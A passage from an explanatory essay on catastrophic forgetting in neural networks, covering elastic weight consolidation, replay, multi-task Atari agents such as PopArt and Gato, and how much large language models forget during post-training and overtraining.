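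The Bayesian derivation covers two tasks. For a third task, C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used two sets of springs, one tying the weights to their values after A and the other to their values after B. In *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), a letter to the journal that had published EWC, Huszár objected that the two-set penalty no longer follows from Bayes' rule. The weights after B already reflect the pull of A's springs, so keeping a separate set at A's values counts A twice.

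A model with one weight shows how the original form of EWC can give an early task too much influence. The loss for task A is half the squared distance of the weight from 0, and the losses for tasks B and C are each half the squared distance from 1. The tasks have equal importance, so joint training would give the average of 0, 1 and 1, which is 0.67. In sequential training with EWC, the weight is 0 after A and 0.5 after B. During training on C, the original method adds one quadratic penalty centered at 0 and another centered at 0.5. The resulting weight is the average of 0, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5 and too close to A's optimum.

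Huszár's correction uses one spring, attached at the latest value (0.5) and as stiff as the two old springs together. The result is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67, the same as joint training. The correction also stores only the latest weights and a running total of the Fisher information, so its storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Separate springs add two numbers per weight for each new task.

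The bias might never show up in an experiment. Huszár points out that a researcher who tunes λ separately for each task can give later tasks more importance and unknowingly cancel some of the double-counting.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, accepted that the two versions differ once there are more than two tasks, and that his looks better on a small regression problem, but defended their own penalty as "empirically valid". Later that year, a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS was surprised to see a method of Huszár's type beat EWC by a wide margin in a submitted paper, and noted that the comparison was "still in debate".

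Huszár seems to me to be right on the theoretical point, but it concerns how EWC distributes protection among old tasks. It does not cast doubt on the finding that protecting important weights reduces forgetting.

Both versions also have trouble with long sequences. Each task stiffens some springs and none loosens them, so the network gradually becomes less able to learn. EWC changes the balance between stability and plasticity but doesn't remove the trade-off. According to *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a 2026 review, penalties of this kind break down as tasks become more dissimilar, and they need careful tuning to balance forgetting against rigidity.

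### A new column for each task

Progressive networks avoid the trade-off by never changing the weights learned on earlier tasks. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which trains a separate network, called a column, for each task. After the first column has learned its task, its weights are permanently frozen. The second column starts from random weights and trains on the second task. Its layers receive inputs from the layer below and, through lateral connections, the features that the first column computes.

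Training the second column changes only its own weights and the lateral connections leading into it. The second column can use, modify or ignore the features it receives from the first. No connections run back to the first column, so its outputs stay exactly the same and the design makes forgetting impossible.

Training a separate network for each Atari game would also avoid forgetting, but a progressive network can use what it learned on one game to learn the next. This brings it closer to the cumulative, transferable knowledge that Marcus asked for. The transfer only works forwards, however, so the first column cannot benefit from anything the network learns on the tenth game.

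The model grows with each task, as Hadsell, one of the developers, had warned. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the growth as linear, with one new network, or column, for each task. The number of lateral connections can grow faster, since each new column may connect to every earlier one. Ten tasks give 45 pairs of columns, and a hundred tasks give 4,950. Some of this growth is avoidable, because new columns do not use their full capacity and could be smaller.

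The system also has to select the right column for each input. In the worked examples, a person can see whether an input belongs to task A or task B. A robot that switches between jobs without being told which one it is on has to identify the task, and an error sends the input to a column trained for a different task.

### Replay and the theory of two memory systems

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into training on a new one. In the two-weight example, storing A's single example and training on it together with B's is joint training. With real tasks, a system usually stores only a small sample of the old data, which may not represent the rest.

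The idea comes partly from a theory about the brain. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, which drew on the experiments with forgetting in neural networks described in the first section. They proposed that the brain has two learning systems because one could not both record individual experiences quickly and extract what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, does the first, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, does the second slowly. The hippocampus reactivates its recordings over time, so the neocortex receives new experiences mixed with old ones and can absorb them gradually.

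In one of their simulations, a small network had learned facts about several living things, including birds that fly and fish that swim. When the researchers then trained it on a penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it knew about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the other examples, the network learned more slowly but added the penguin with little damage to its existing knowledge.

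On this account, catastrophic forgetting is a reason for the brain's design as well as a defect of neural networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that replay requires storing and replaying more data as tasks accumulate, so they looked to another biological process, the protection of individual synapses. The two approaches are compatible, and the group's Atari network used replay within each game and EWC to preserve skills between games.

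Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) found a more efficient way to use stored examples. Their method, Gradient Episodic Memory, keeps a small set of examples from each earlier task. Before each training step on new data, it checks whether the step would increase the loss on any of these sets. If so, it replaces the step with the closest one that would not.

In the two-weight example, training on B first lowers w1 slightly below 1, which takes A's output just under 2. From then on, lowering w1 alone would make A worse, so the closest permitted step lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount. The weights move along the line from (1,1) towards (0,2), a path that diagonal EWC cannot follow. They end very close to (0,2), with A's output slightly under its target.

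The method forbids only steps that would harm earlier tasks, so the network can get better at those tasks by learning later ones. EWC penalizes any change to an important weight, even one that would improve an earlier task.

A system that cannot keep old data, perhaps because they are private, can try to generate substitutes. In generative replay, a second network learns to produce examples resembling the old data, and the old version of the main network labels them. The second network must also avoid forgetting how to produce earlier examples. It usually does this by training on its own earlier output, so any faults in that output can accumulate. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* lists privacy, storage and computing requirements among the things that such systems trade off against better retention.

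### Comparisons and the importance of task labels

By 2017 researchers had proposed many remedies for forgetting, but had mostly tested them on different problems. Ronald Kemker and colleagues compared several under the same conditions in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Besides handwritten digits, they used photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of everyday sounds. They tested the remedies by scrambling the inputs, adding new classes in stages, and switching from images to sounds or back.

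The best method depended on the kind of test. EWC did far better with scrambled inputs, as in the permuted MNIST test where it had first succeeded, than with added classes, where methods that rehearsed old examples did best. Kemker and colleagues concluded that catastrophic forgetting was not yet solved.

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias explained much of this disagreement in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, published in 2019. They noticed that experiments differed in whether the network knew which task a test example came from. To separate the possibilities, they divided the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a network on one pair after another. They then asked one of three questions:

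| Scenario | Does the network know which pair the image comes from? | Question it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Which of these two digits is it? |
| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not work it out | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? |
| Class-incremental | No, and it has to work it out | Which of the ten digits is it? |

The images and the order of training were the same in all three scenarios, but EWC's accuracy varied widely. It was about 99% in the task-incremental scenario and about 64% in the domain-incremental one, where guessing would give 50%. In the class-incremental scenario it was about 20%, no better than plain gradient descent and the same as a network that labels every image as an 8 or a 9, the last pair it trained on. Generative replay scored above 90% in all three scenarios.

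Forgetting only partly explains the failure at 20%. In the last stage the network trains only on 8s and 9s, so nothing teaches it to tell an 8 from a 3. EWC can protect a distinction the network has already learned, such as 2 from 3, but not one it never learned. Replay mixes old digits with new ones during training, so the network can learn to tell them apart.

Other ways of protecting old tasks depend on task labels even more directly. *Three types of incremental learning*, a 2022 follow-up by van de Ven, Tolias and Tinne Tuytelaars, describes a method that switches off a different random subset of the network's units for each task. This reduces interference between tasks, but the label is needed to choose which units to switch off. The same study ran EWC with a separate penalty for every earlier task, the form that Huszár had criticised in 2018.

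The Atari network handled the problem of labels with an added component that identified the game. This was relatively easy because Pong and Breakout look very different on screen. It would be harder for a household robot, because a kitchen looks much the same whether the next job is cooking or cleaning.

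## Training on many tasks at once, from Atari games to language models

Elastic weight consolidation, progressive networks and replay are designed for tasks that arrive one after another. The second reply to the argument is that tasks don't always have to arrive that way. If developers can collect the data for every task beforehand, they can mix it and train one network on all the tasks at once. The network never trains on one task while neglecting the rest, so forgetting need not arise.

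Joint training minimises the sum of the losses on all N tasks:

L(w) = L_1(w) + L_2(w) + … + L_N(w)

Each step follows the slope of the whole sum, so a change that helps one task and harms another affects both terms. This is why joint training of the two-weight model settled at (0,2), which solves both tasks. With real data, each step uses a small random batch from the mixture, which gives the same direction on average.

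To train a network on many tasks at once, the developer needs data for all of them at the same time and has to train on the whole mixture again to add another. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so a network learns them less well together than separately. According to The Verge, Hadsell said in 2016 that nobody could train a network on all the Atari games at once, and gave interference as the reason.

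### Single networks with many teachers

By November 2015, two groups had already built networks that played several Atari games. One was a DeepMind group that included Hadsell. In *Policy Distillation*, this group (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) first trained a separate DQN on each of ten games. Each DQN then acted as a teacher, playing its own game while the researchers recorded the screens it saw and its estimate of the reward that would follow each joystick action. They then trained a single new network, the student, on the recordings from all ten games.

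The student did not copy the estimates themselves, because their size varies from game to game. The researchers turned each teacher's estimates into probabilities for the actions, using the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

Q(a) is the estimate for action a, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. Suppose a teacher expects 1.00 points from moving left and 1.02 from moving right. The two actions get almost equal probabilities when τ is 1, but moving right gets 88% when τ is 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues chose. The sharper probabilities suit DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimate, however small its lead.

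The student had about four times as many weights as one teacher, and it reached 89.3% of the teachers' scores as a geometric mean over the ten games. It scored 155% of its teacher's result on Seaquest but only 32% on Space Invaders. These percentages are relative to the DQN teachers, which played some games better than people and others worse.

Rusu and colleagues gave the student a separate output layer for each game and told it which game it was playing. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, taught a student eight games by a similar method, but all the games shared one output layer, with an output for each of the 18 possible joystick actions. The student was the same size as one teacher.

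Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to its teachers on seven of the eight games. That is generous, since its best scores on Crazy Climber and Space Invaders were less than two-thirds of the teachers' best. On Seaquest, which the teacher itself played poorly, the student's best score was 24% of the teacher's. Still, a network with no more weights than a single-game DQN played most of the eight games competently after training on only 25 million frames of each, while the teachers had trained on up to 50 million.

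The Toronto group also faced the storage problem that Kirkpatrick and colleagues would later raise as an objection to joint training. Storing a million frames for every game, as DQN did for one, was impractical, so they kept 100,000 frames per game, and training stayed stable. Eight games therefore needed 800,000 frames, fewer than DQN stored for a single game. The total still grows with the number of games, but at a tenth of the rate that DQN's memory size would suggest.

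A larger student, trained on 13 games, gave some evidence of the transfer that Marcus would ask for. Parisotto and colleagues used its weights as the starting point for learning a new game, Breakout. After 2 million frames this network scored 102 points, against 5 for one that started from random weights. They suggest that it had learned to detect a ball by playing Pong. But the pretrained network learned Robotank, a tank game with a first-person view, more slowly than the one that started from random weights. The researchers also removed the student's output layer before training it on a new game, so the experiment did not add a fourteenth game to the original 13.

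### How far the 2015 networks answer Hadsell

Both projects are evidence that the rules of different games can share one set of weights. If the rules were incompatible, no training method could have produced the student networks.

However, neither project trained a good multi-game player directly from game scores. Rusu and colleagues tried this with DQN, switching between games during training. On three games the network reached 83.5% of the single-game scores, while a distilled network of the same size reached 116.9%. In preliminary runs on ten games, DQN did no better than chance on most, and the group dropped the comparison. Parisotto and colleagues trained a DQN jointly on eight games. It did reasonably well at a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress at others, including Pong and Breakout.

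Hadsell's statement therefore fits her own group's results only if she meant training directly from scores. Neither group had tried all the Atari games, so it was still unknown whether one network could learn them all.

The cause she named is also only one of several. Rusu and colleagues blamed interference between the ways of playing, but also differences in the size of the rewards and the general instability of learning to estimate future reward. Changing one of these at a time while keeping the same games could show how much each mattered.

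### Learning 57 games directly

By 2018 DeepMind had a system fast enough to train on the full set of 57 Atari games. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) divided the work between many *actors*, copies of the network that play games, and a *learner* that updates the weights from the recorded play. A fixed number of actors played each game, so the learner received experience from all 57 throughout training. The network received no label for the game it was playing.

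To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each score to a percentage of human performance:

(score − score of random play) / (human score − score of random play)

IMPALA's single network had a median score of only 59.7% of human performance across the 57 games, but it had learned from the game scores alone, without teachers. Separate IMPALA networks for each game did far better, with a mean of 957.6% against 176.9% for the single network. A few games with very high scores inflate both means, which is why the median is the usual measure.

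Learning tasks together can also help. The same researchers used a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional simulated world, including navigation, following instructions and laser tag. The jointly trained network averaged 49.4% of human performance, and the separately trained networks averaged 44.5%. Part of the gap came from a procedure that adjusted the joint network's settings during training. Without it, the joint network scored 46.5%, still slightly ahead of the separate networks. Interference thus depends on which tasks are trained together, since all the tasks in this set share a first-person view and the same physics, while most Atari games look and work differently from one another.

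### Why one game can dominate, and how PopArt corrects it

A system like IMPALA learns to predict its *return*, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The size of each update is proportional to the error, the difference between the observed and predicted returns. Suppose returns in one game average 2,500 and typically vary by 500, while in another they average 10 and vary by 2. A typical error is then 500 in the first game and 2 in the second. The first game therefore changes the shared weights 250 times as much, even though the network may have learned both games equally well.

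Differences of this size occur in practice. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) found in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that average returns exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling.

DQN and IMPALA dealt with this by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping changes the goal, because a network that gets the same credit for small and large rewards learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting the valuable ones. It also leaves part of the imbalance in place, since a game that gives a point every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a point every minute, and returns grow as the network improves.

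PopArt rescales the returns instead. For each game i it keeps a running average μ_i of the returns and their standard deviation σ_i, which measures how much they vary. The network predicts a normalised value n_i, and the prediction in the game's own units is v_i = σ_i n_i + μ_i. Training then uses the error

(G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i

In the example, an error of 500 in the first game and an error of 2 in the second both become 1, so the two games move the weights equally far. The same rescaling applies to the updates that train the network to choose actions.

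Rescaling creates a difficulty of its own, because μ and σ change as the network improves. Suppose a game's μ is 10 and its σ is 2, and the network outputs n = 1, which means a prediction of 12. If its returns then rise until μ is 20 and σ is 4, the same output would mean 24, and the network would have to relearn what it knew. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer whenever the statistics change. If that layer computes n = w·f + b from features f, the new values are

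w′ = (σ/σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

In the example the output becomes −2, and 4 × (−2) + 20 is again 12.

Hessel and colleagues added this rescaling, called PopArt, to IMPALA and trained one network on the same 57 games. Its median score was 110.7% of human performance, against 59.7% without PopArt. On the original, unclipped rewards, the median stayed above 100% with PopArt but fell to 0.3% without it, so plain IMPALA learned essentially nothing on at least half of the games.

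PopArt also makes a separate return prediction for each game, which gives the network some extra capacity. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers gave IMPALA separate predictions without rescaling. It did slightly worse than before, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

This is the best available test of Hadsell's explanation. The rules of the games and nearly all of the network were the same with and without PopArt, so much of the apparent conflict between rules came from differences in the scale of the scores. Some interference probably remained, since a median above 100% is compatible with poor play on nearly half of the games, and separate IMPALA networks had scored far higher. When the researchers started each game from a position taken from human play, the median fell to 101.5% with clipped rewards and 93.7% without clipping.

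The joint network processed 200 million frames per game, or 11.4 billion in total, as many as 57 separate DQN networks would use at that rate. The researchers trained 24 such networks at once to tune their settings, which brings the number of frames to about 274 billion. Retraining from the start to add a fifty-eighth game would take 11.6 billion frames per network, of which only 200 million would come from the new game. Simulated games take little enough computation to make such retraining possible. Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that learning many tasks in parallel is more complicated outside simulation, although they think enough resources could solve the problem.

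### Predicting the next action as if it were the next word

In 2022 two groups trained multi-game networks the way developers train language models. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of DQN networks learning 41 games, from their first attempts to expert play. Each recording was cut into *tokens*, small units of data. Each step of play became 36 tokens for patches of the screen, one for the return still to come, one for the action and one for the reward. A network with 200 million weights learned to predict the return, action and reward tokens from the tokens before them, without playing any games during training.

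A network that only imitated the recordings would reproduce their uneven quality of play. To avoid this, the trained network first predicts which returns are plausible from the current position. The system then picks one, with a strong bias towards high values, and the network chooses an action to match it.

The network scored 126% of human performance, against 101% for the recordings. These figures are averages over the middle half of the games, a measure that tends to be higher than the median. Lee and colleagues report 95% by this measure and 79% by the median for a smaller version of their network, so the 126% does not show that their network beat PopArt's. Networks trained on a single game still scored higher. The researchers had also left out games on which DQN was not clearly better than random play, which made the set easier than the full 57.

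They reserved five more games to test adaptation. Pretraining on the 41 games helped the network learn each new game from 1% of the usual recordings. However, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each game, so no single copy had to learn all five.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. Most were games and other control tasks, and the rest were drawn from text and captioned images. The team converted words, image patches, button presses and robot arm movements into one kind of token sequence, and mixed material from the different domains in every training batch. With the same weights, Gato could hold a simple conversation, caption a photograph, stack blocks with a real robot arm and play Atari. Hadsell, who was again on the team, had said in October 2016 that no network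 could recognise images, play Space Invaders and listen to music. Gato did the first two kinds of task but was not trained on sound.

Gato could do many tasks, but often not very well. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, and its chat was often superficial or wrong. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so at 44.

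The difference measures how much performance Gato lost by learning many tasks at that size. Reed and colleagues think a larger network would close some of the gap, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. The gap may also be partly due to Atari making up only about a fifth of Gato's training mixture.

| System | Atari games in one network | Source of training data | Result |
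|---|---|---|---|
| Policy distillation (2015) | 10 | Ten DQN teachers | 89.3% of the teachers' scores |
| Actor-Mimic (2015) | 8 | Eight DQN teachers | 24% to 108% of the teachers' best scores |
| IMPALA (2018) | 57 | Its own play | Median 59.7% of human |
| PopArt (2018) | 57 | Its own play, with rescaled returns | Median 110.7% of human |
| Multi-game Decision Transformer (2022) | 41 | Recordings of DQN networks | 126% of human, averaged over the middle half of games |
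| Gato (2022) | 51 standard games, among 604 tasks | Recordings of specialist networks | Human average or better on 23 games |

### Language models as joint training

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous mixture of text, and its only task is to predict the next token. The loss is the sum, over every token in the batch, of

−log p(token | the tokens before it)

One batch may contain a chemistry abstract, a Python program and a Spanish news report. Predicting the next token of each draws on a different skill, and every update has to work for all of them. Nobody needs to list the skills in advance or mark the boundaries between them. A model may see most documents only once, but the mixture stays roughly the same throughout training, so the model keeps practicing every skill.

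Language modelling also avoids most of the trouble that PopArt corrects, because the loss on every token is in the same units. A model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, on a token of either poetry or code. Hessel and colleagues suggested that this natural scaling helps explain why joint training had spread faster in supervised learning, where the correct outputs are known, than in reinforcement learning. Developers still have to choose the proportions of each kind of text, because one kind can crowd out another if there is much more of it. Reed and colleagues, for example, raised the share of their larger and better datasets by hand.

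Even with pretraining, adding a skill by putting new material into the mixture means training on the mixture again. In-context learning avoids this for some tasks. A user might give the model three product reviews, label the favourable ones "blue" and the others "green", and add a fourth without a label. A capable model follows the pattern and labels the fourth, although nobody trained it on that code. The weights do not change, so the new task cannot overwrite an old one. Reed and colleagues cite PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, as one built to learn hundreds of text tasks from a few examples in this way.

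Gato could not learn new control tasks from demonstrations in its input, which held only 1,024 tokens, too few for an informative demonstration. In the format that Lee and colleagues used, where one step of Atari play takes 39 tokens, 1,024 tokens cover 26 steps, or less than two seconds of a game. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gato on new tasks, which changes its weights and could again cause forgetting. With 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the fine-tuned network succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same task.

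### Generalist agents in 2025

Later agents combine games with other tasks. *OmniActor* (2025) describes one of them, GEA, which Szot and colleagues developed the same year. GEA is a single system that covers video games, robot control, planning, navigation and the operation of graphical interfaces, and its training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. This range of tasks is evidence of how broad such systems have become, but not of how well GEA plays games.

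Training on every task directly from reward can still go badly. *SEAgent* (2025) concerns an agent that learns to operate computer programs. Its developers first trained one model on all the programs at once, and it did worse than models that each specialised in one program. They then used the specialists as teachers, as policy distillation had done ten years earlier, and trained a single model on their successful runs. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on all the programs together, this model outperformed both the directly trained model and the specialists combined.

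## How much large pretrained models forget under fine-tuning

Pretraining mixes its data, but developers then train the same weights further in several stages, known together as post-training. Some developers first continue pretraining on a large body of code or mathematics to make a specialist model. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, so that the model learns to respond to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Later stages, often using reinforcement learning, teach the model to reason at length or to write answers that people prefer. Post-training is a form of sequential training because each stage brings new data and largely omits the old mixture.

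After instruction tuning, language models clearly keep much of what they learned in pretraining, since chatbots can still discuss chemistry and translate Spanish. They therefore forget less severely than DeepMind's Atari network did under ordinary gradient descent. Researchers disagree about how much the models lose and whether larger models lose less.

### The early disagreement over scale

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that resistance improved with size. They also found that larger pretrained networks represent different classes with features that overlap less, which fits the formula in the first section, where less overlap means less damage. According to Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping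 Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, the networks in the 2022 study had up to about 100 million weights, and experiments on language showed similar trends to those on images.

The same year, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan published *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They taught a language model with up to 11 billion weights eight new tasks in a row, and it kept most of its performance on the earlier ones. They credited pretraining, but they also mixed a small sample of old examples into each new task, a method called replay. The result is good evidence that a pretrained model forgets little with a small amount of replay, but weaker evidence that it needs no replay.

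Luo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 study of continual fine-tuning. They tested language models with 1 to 7 billion weights and found that larger models forgot more. Harmon and colleagues reported a loss of about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Kalajdzievski (2024) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. Forgetting still occurs with LoRA, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *HyperRepair*. The added weights change the model's outputs on every input, including those unrelated to the new task. Kalajdzievski found that forgetting increased with the number of training steps.

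These studies conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest, because they covered different ranges of model size and Scialom's group used replay. The researchers also built their own sequences of tasks, which may not resemble the post-training that developers carry out.

### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon and colleagues tested models that developers had already post-trained. They assembled nearly 30 pairs, each an open model before and after some stage of training, and gave both versions the same multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 12 public benchmarks and covered close to 100 subjects.

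Earlier studies mostly compared average accuracy before and after training. Harmon and colleagues object that this treats all questions as interchangeable, although knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They instead compare answers question by question, counting a question as lost if the model answered it correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and as gained in the reverse case.

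Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer may still guess it. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, it must have guessed correctly on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. With accuracy a before training and a′ afterwards, they estimate the share of questions lost through luck as

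(1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1)

The estimate for questions gained through luck is the same. They subtract it from both counts.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards, having lost 13 and gained 3. The correction is 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.02, or 2 questions, which leaves 11 lost and 1 gained. About 7 of the original 80 correct answers were lucky, so the model knew about 73 and has lost 15% of them. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% with nothing gained, gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

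The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 four-option questions both times, knows the same answers each time, and guesses afresh on the rest. About 7 of its correct answers the first time are lucky guesses. It gets about 5 of those wrong the second time and gains 5 others in the same way. The formula subtracts only 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 1.3 questions, leaving an apparent loss of nearly 4 even though the model has forgotten nothing. The correction falls short because it applies the model's overall error rate of 20% to the lucky answers, although a model guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time.

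Real models do not guess entirely afresh, so the error is smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, gives an idea of the size of this error. It seems to have barely changed from the model it was trained from, yet it lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Differences of a point or so between models therefore mean little.

### Which stages of post-training cost most

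Harmon and colleagues call a loss of less than 10% of all questions low, 10% to 20% moderate, and more than 20% high. By this standard, most stages of post-training cause low to moderate forgetting. The figures below are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights and come from the more detailed tables in an earlier version of the paper (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025). The last column divides the number of questions lost by the number the model answered correctly beforehand.

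| Further training | Resulting model | Lost (% of questions) | Gained (% of questions) | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | 14% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |
| Reasoning, straight after pretraining | R1 Distill Llama | 9.3 | 15.4 | 17% |
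| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 14% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 | 28% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of maths | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 53% |

The worst losses in the table come from long training on narrow data. OpenMath2 lost about half of its starting model's knowledge, while OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mixture, lost about a seventh. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the breadth of the data explains part of this gap, but they found no single factor that explained all the results of large-scale reasoning training. The models also came from different developers who used different recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of breadth.

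Gains were largest in maths and logic. After instruction tuning, the Qwen model correctly answered 19.0% of the maths questions that it had previously got wrong, while it lost only 4.2% that it had previously got right. Much of the gain probably reflects easier access to knowledge the model already had, since a model fresh from pretraining needs carefully written prompts.

Instruction tuning caused the largest losses in the groups labelled Culture and Knowledge, where the same Qwen model lost 16.5% and 15.0% of the questions. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% in Culture. But the Culture group has only two tests, one on sport and one on recommending films, and the Knowledge group includes a test of counting objects. These tests are too narrow to show that instruction tuning makes models forget culture.

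Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights forgot the answers to 8.5%, 8.2%, 8.0% and 6.7% of the questions. As a share of what each model had known, the loss fell more clearly, from 17% for the smallest to 9% for the largest. In the s1.1 family of reasoning models, that share fell from 12% at 7 billion weights to 5% at 32 billion. In the Knowledge category, though, the loss rose from 6.8% in the smallest Qwen model to 23.4% in the one with 14 billion weights, then fell to 15.3% in the largest.

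This supports Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer more than Luo and colleagues, at least for current training methods. Size reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which a model with 67 billion weights got worse at completing sentences after instruction tuning.

Average accuracy would have hidden most of these changes. The Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%, so its average accuracy rose by only about one point, although its results changed on roughly one question in six. The average doesn't help a user who relied on one of the lost answers. It matters more for the claim that networks cannot accumulate skills, because a model that gains as much as it loses is at least not narrowing to its latest task.

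Multiple-choice questions also miss changes in how a model behaves. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) introduced *CapTrack*, a set of tests that also covers a model's default behaviour and its ability to follow a required format, and applied it to models with up to 80 billion weights. They found that forgetting extended well beyond stored knowledge, with marked changes in robustness and default behaviour. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative change. Preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, caused less change and sometimes restored part of what the model had lost. The results also differed between model families.

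### Catastrophic overtraining

Ramasesh's group had found that more pretraining data made networks more resistant to forgetting. Springer and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that this effect can reverse beyond some point, which they call catastrophic overtraining. In one case, they instruction-tuned two versions of a model with 1 billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

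The finding concerns a reversal of order. The longer-trained model is better before fine-tuning and worse afterwards, on tasks that the fine-tuning did not cover. If L(θ) is a model's loss on those tasks, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after shorter and longer pretraining, then

L(θ₂) < L(θ₁) before fine-tuning, but L(θ₂) > L(θ₁) after it.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. They expect the problem to be worst when the fine-tuning task is poorly aligned with pretraining.

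A 2% drop is far smaller than the collapse that "catastrophic" suggests, but it matters to anyone who expects more pretraining to eliminate forgetting. The result does not conflict with Harmon and colleagues' finding about size, since a developer can enlarge a model without pretraining it for longer relative to its size.

One possible explanation is that a network has limited room, so the better its weights fit the pretraining data, the more it has to give up to fit anything else. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether there was also another cause. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, using a range of learning rates (the step size η from the first section). Throughout training they measured the loss on the conversations and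 the models' scores on six tests of general ability.

Fine-tuning lowered the general scores of all four models. Among models that reached the same loss on the new data, those trained with higher learning rates lost more general ability. Limited capacity alone cannot explain this difference, because the models were the same size and fitted the new data equally well.

The effect of each training step suggests an explanation. Rofin and colleagues measured how far the model's internal features rotated from those of the pretrained model. Along a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the improvement on the new data grew more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a full step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 2 degrees, while a half step lowers it by 0.06 and rotates them by 1 degree. Lowering the loss by 0.60 then takes 6 full steps and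 12 degrees of rotation, or 10 half steps and 10 degrees. Smaller steps reach the same loss with less rotation, but they require more training.

They traced overtraining to the learning rate during pretraining. The argument depends on sharpness, the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. For a loss of ½sw², where s is the sharpness, gradient descent changes the weight w to (1 − ηs)w at each step. If ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training becomes unstable. Training at rate η therefore tends to stay where the sharpness is at most about 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1 and 200 when η is 0.01.

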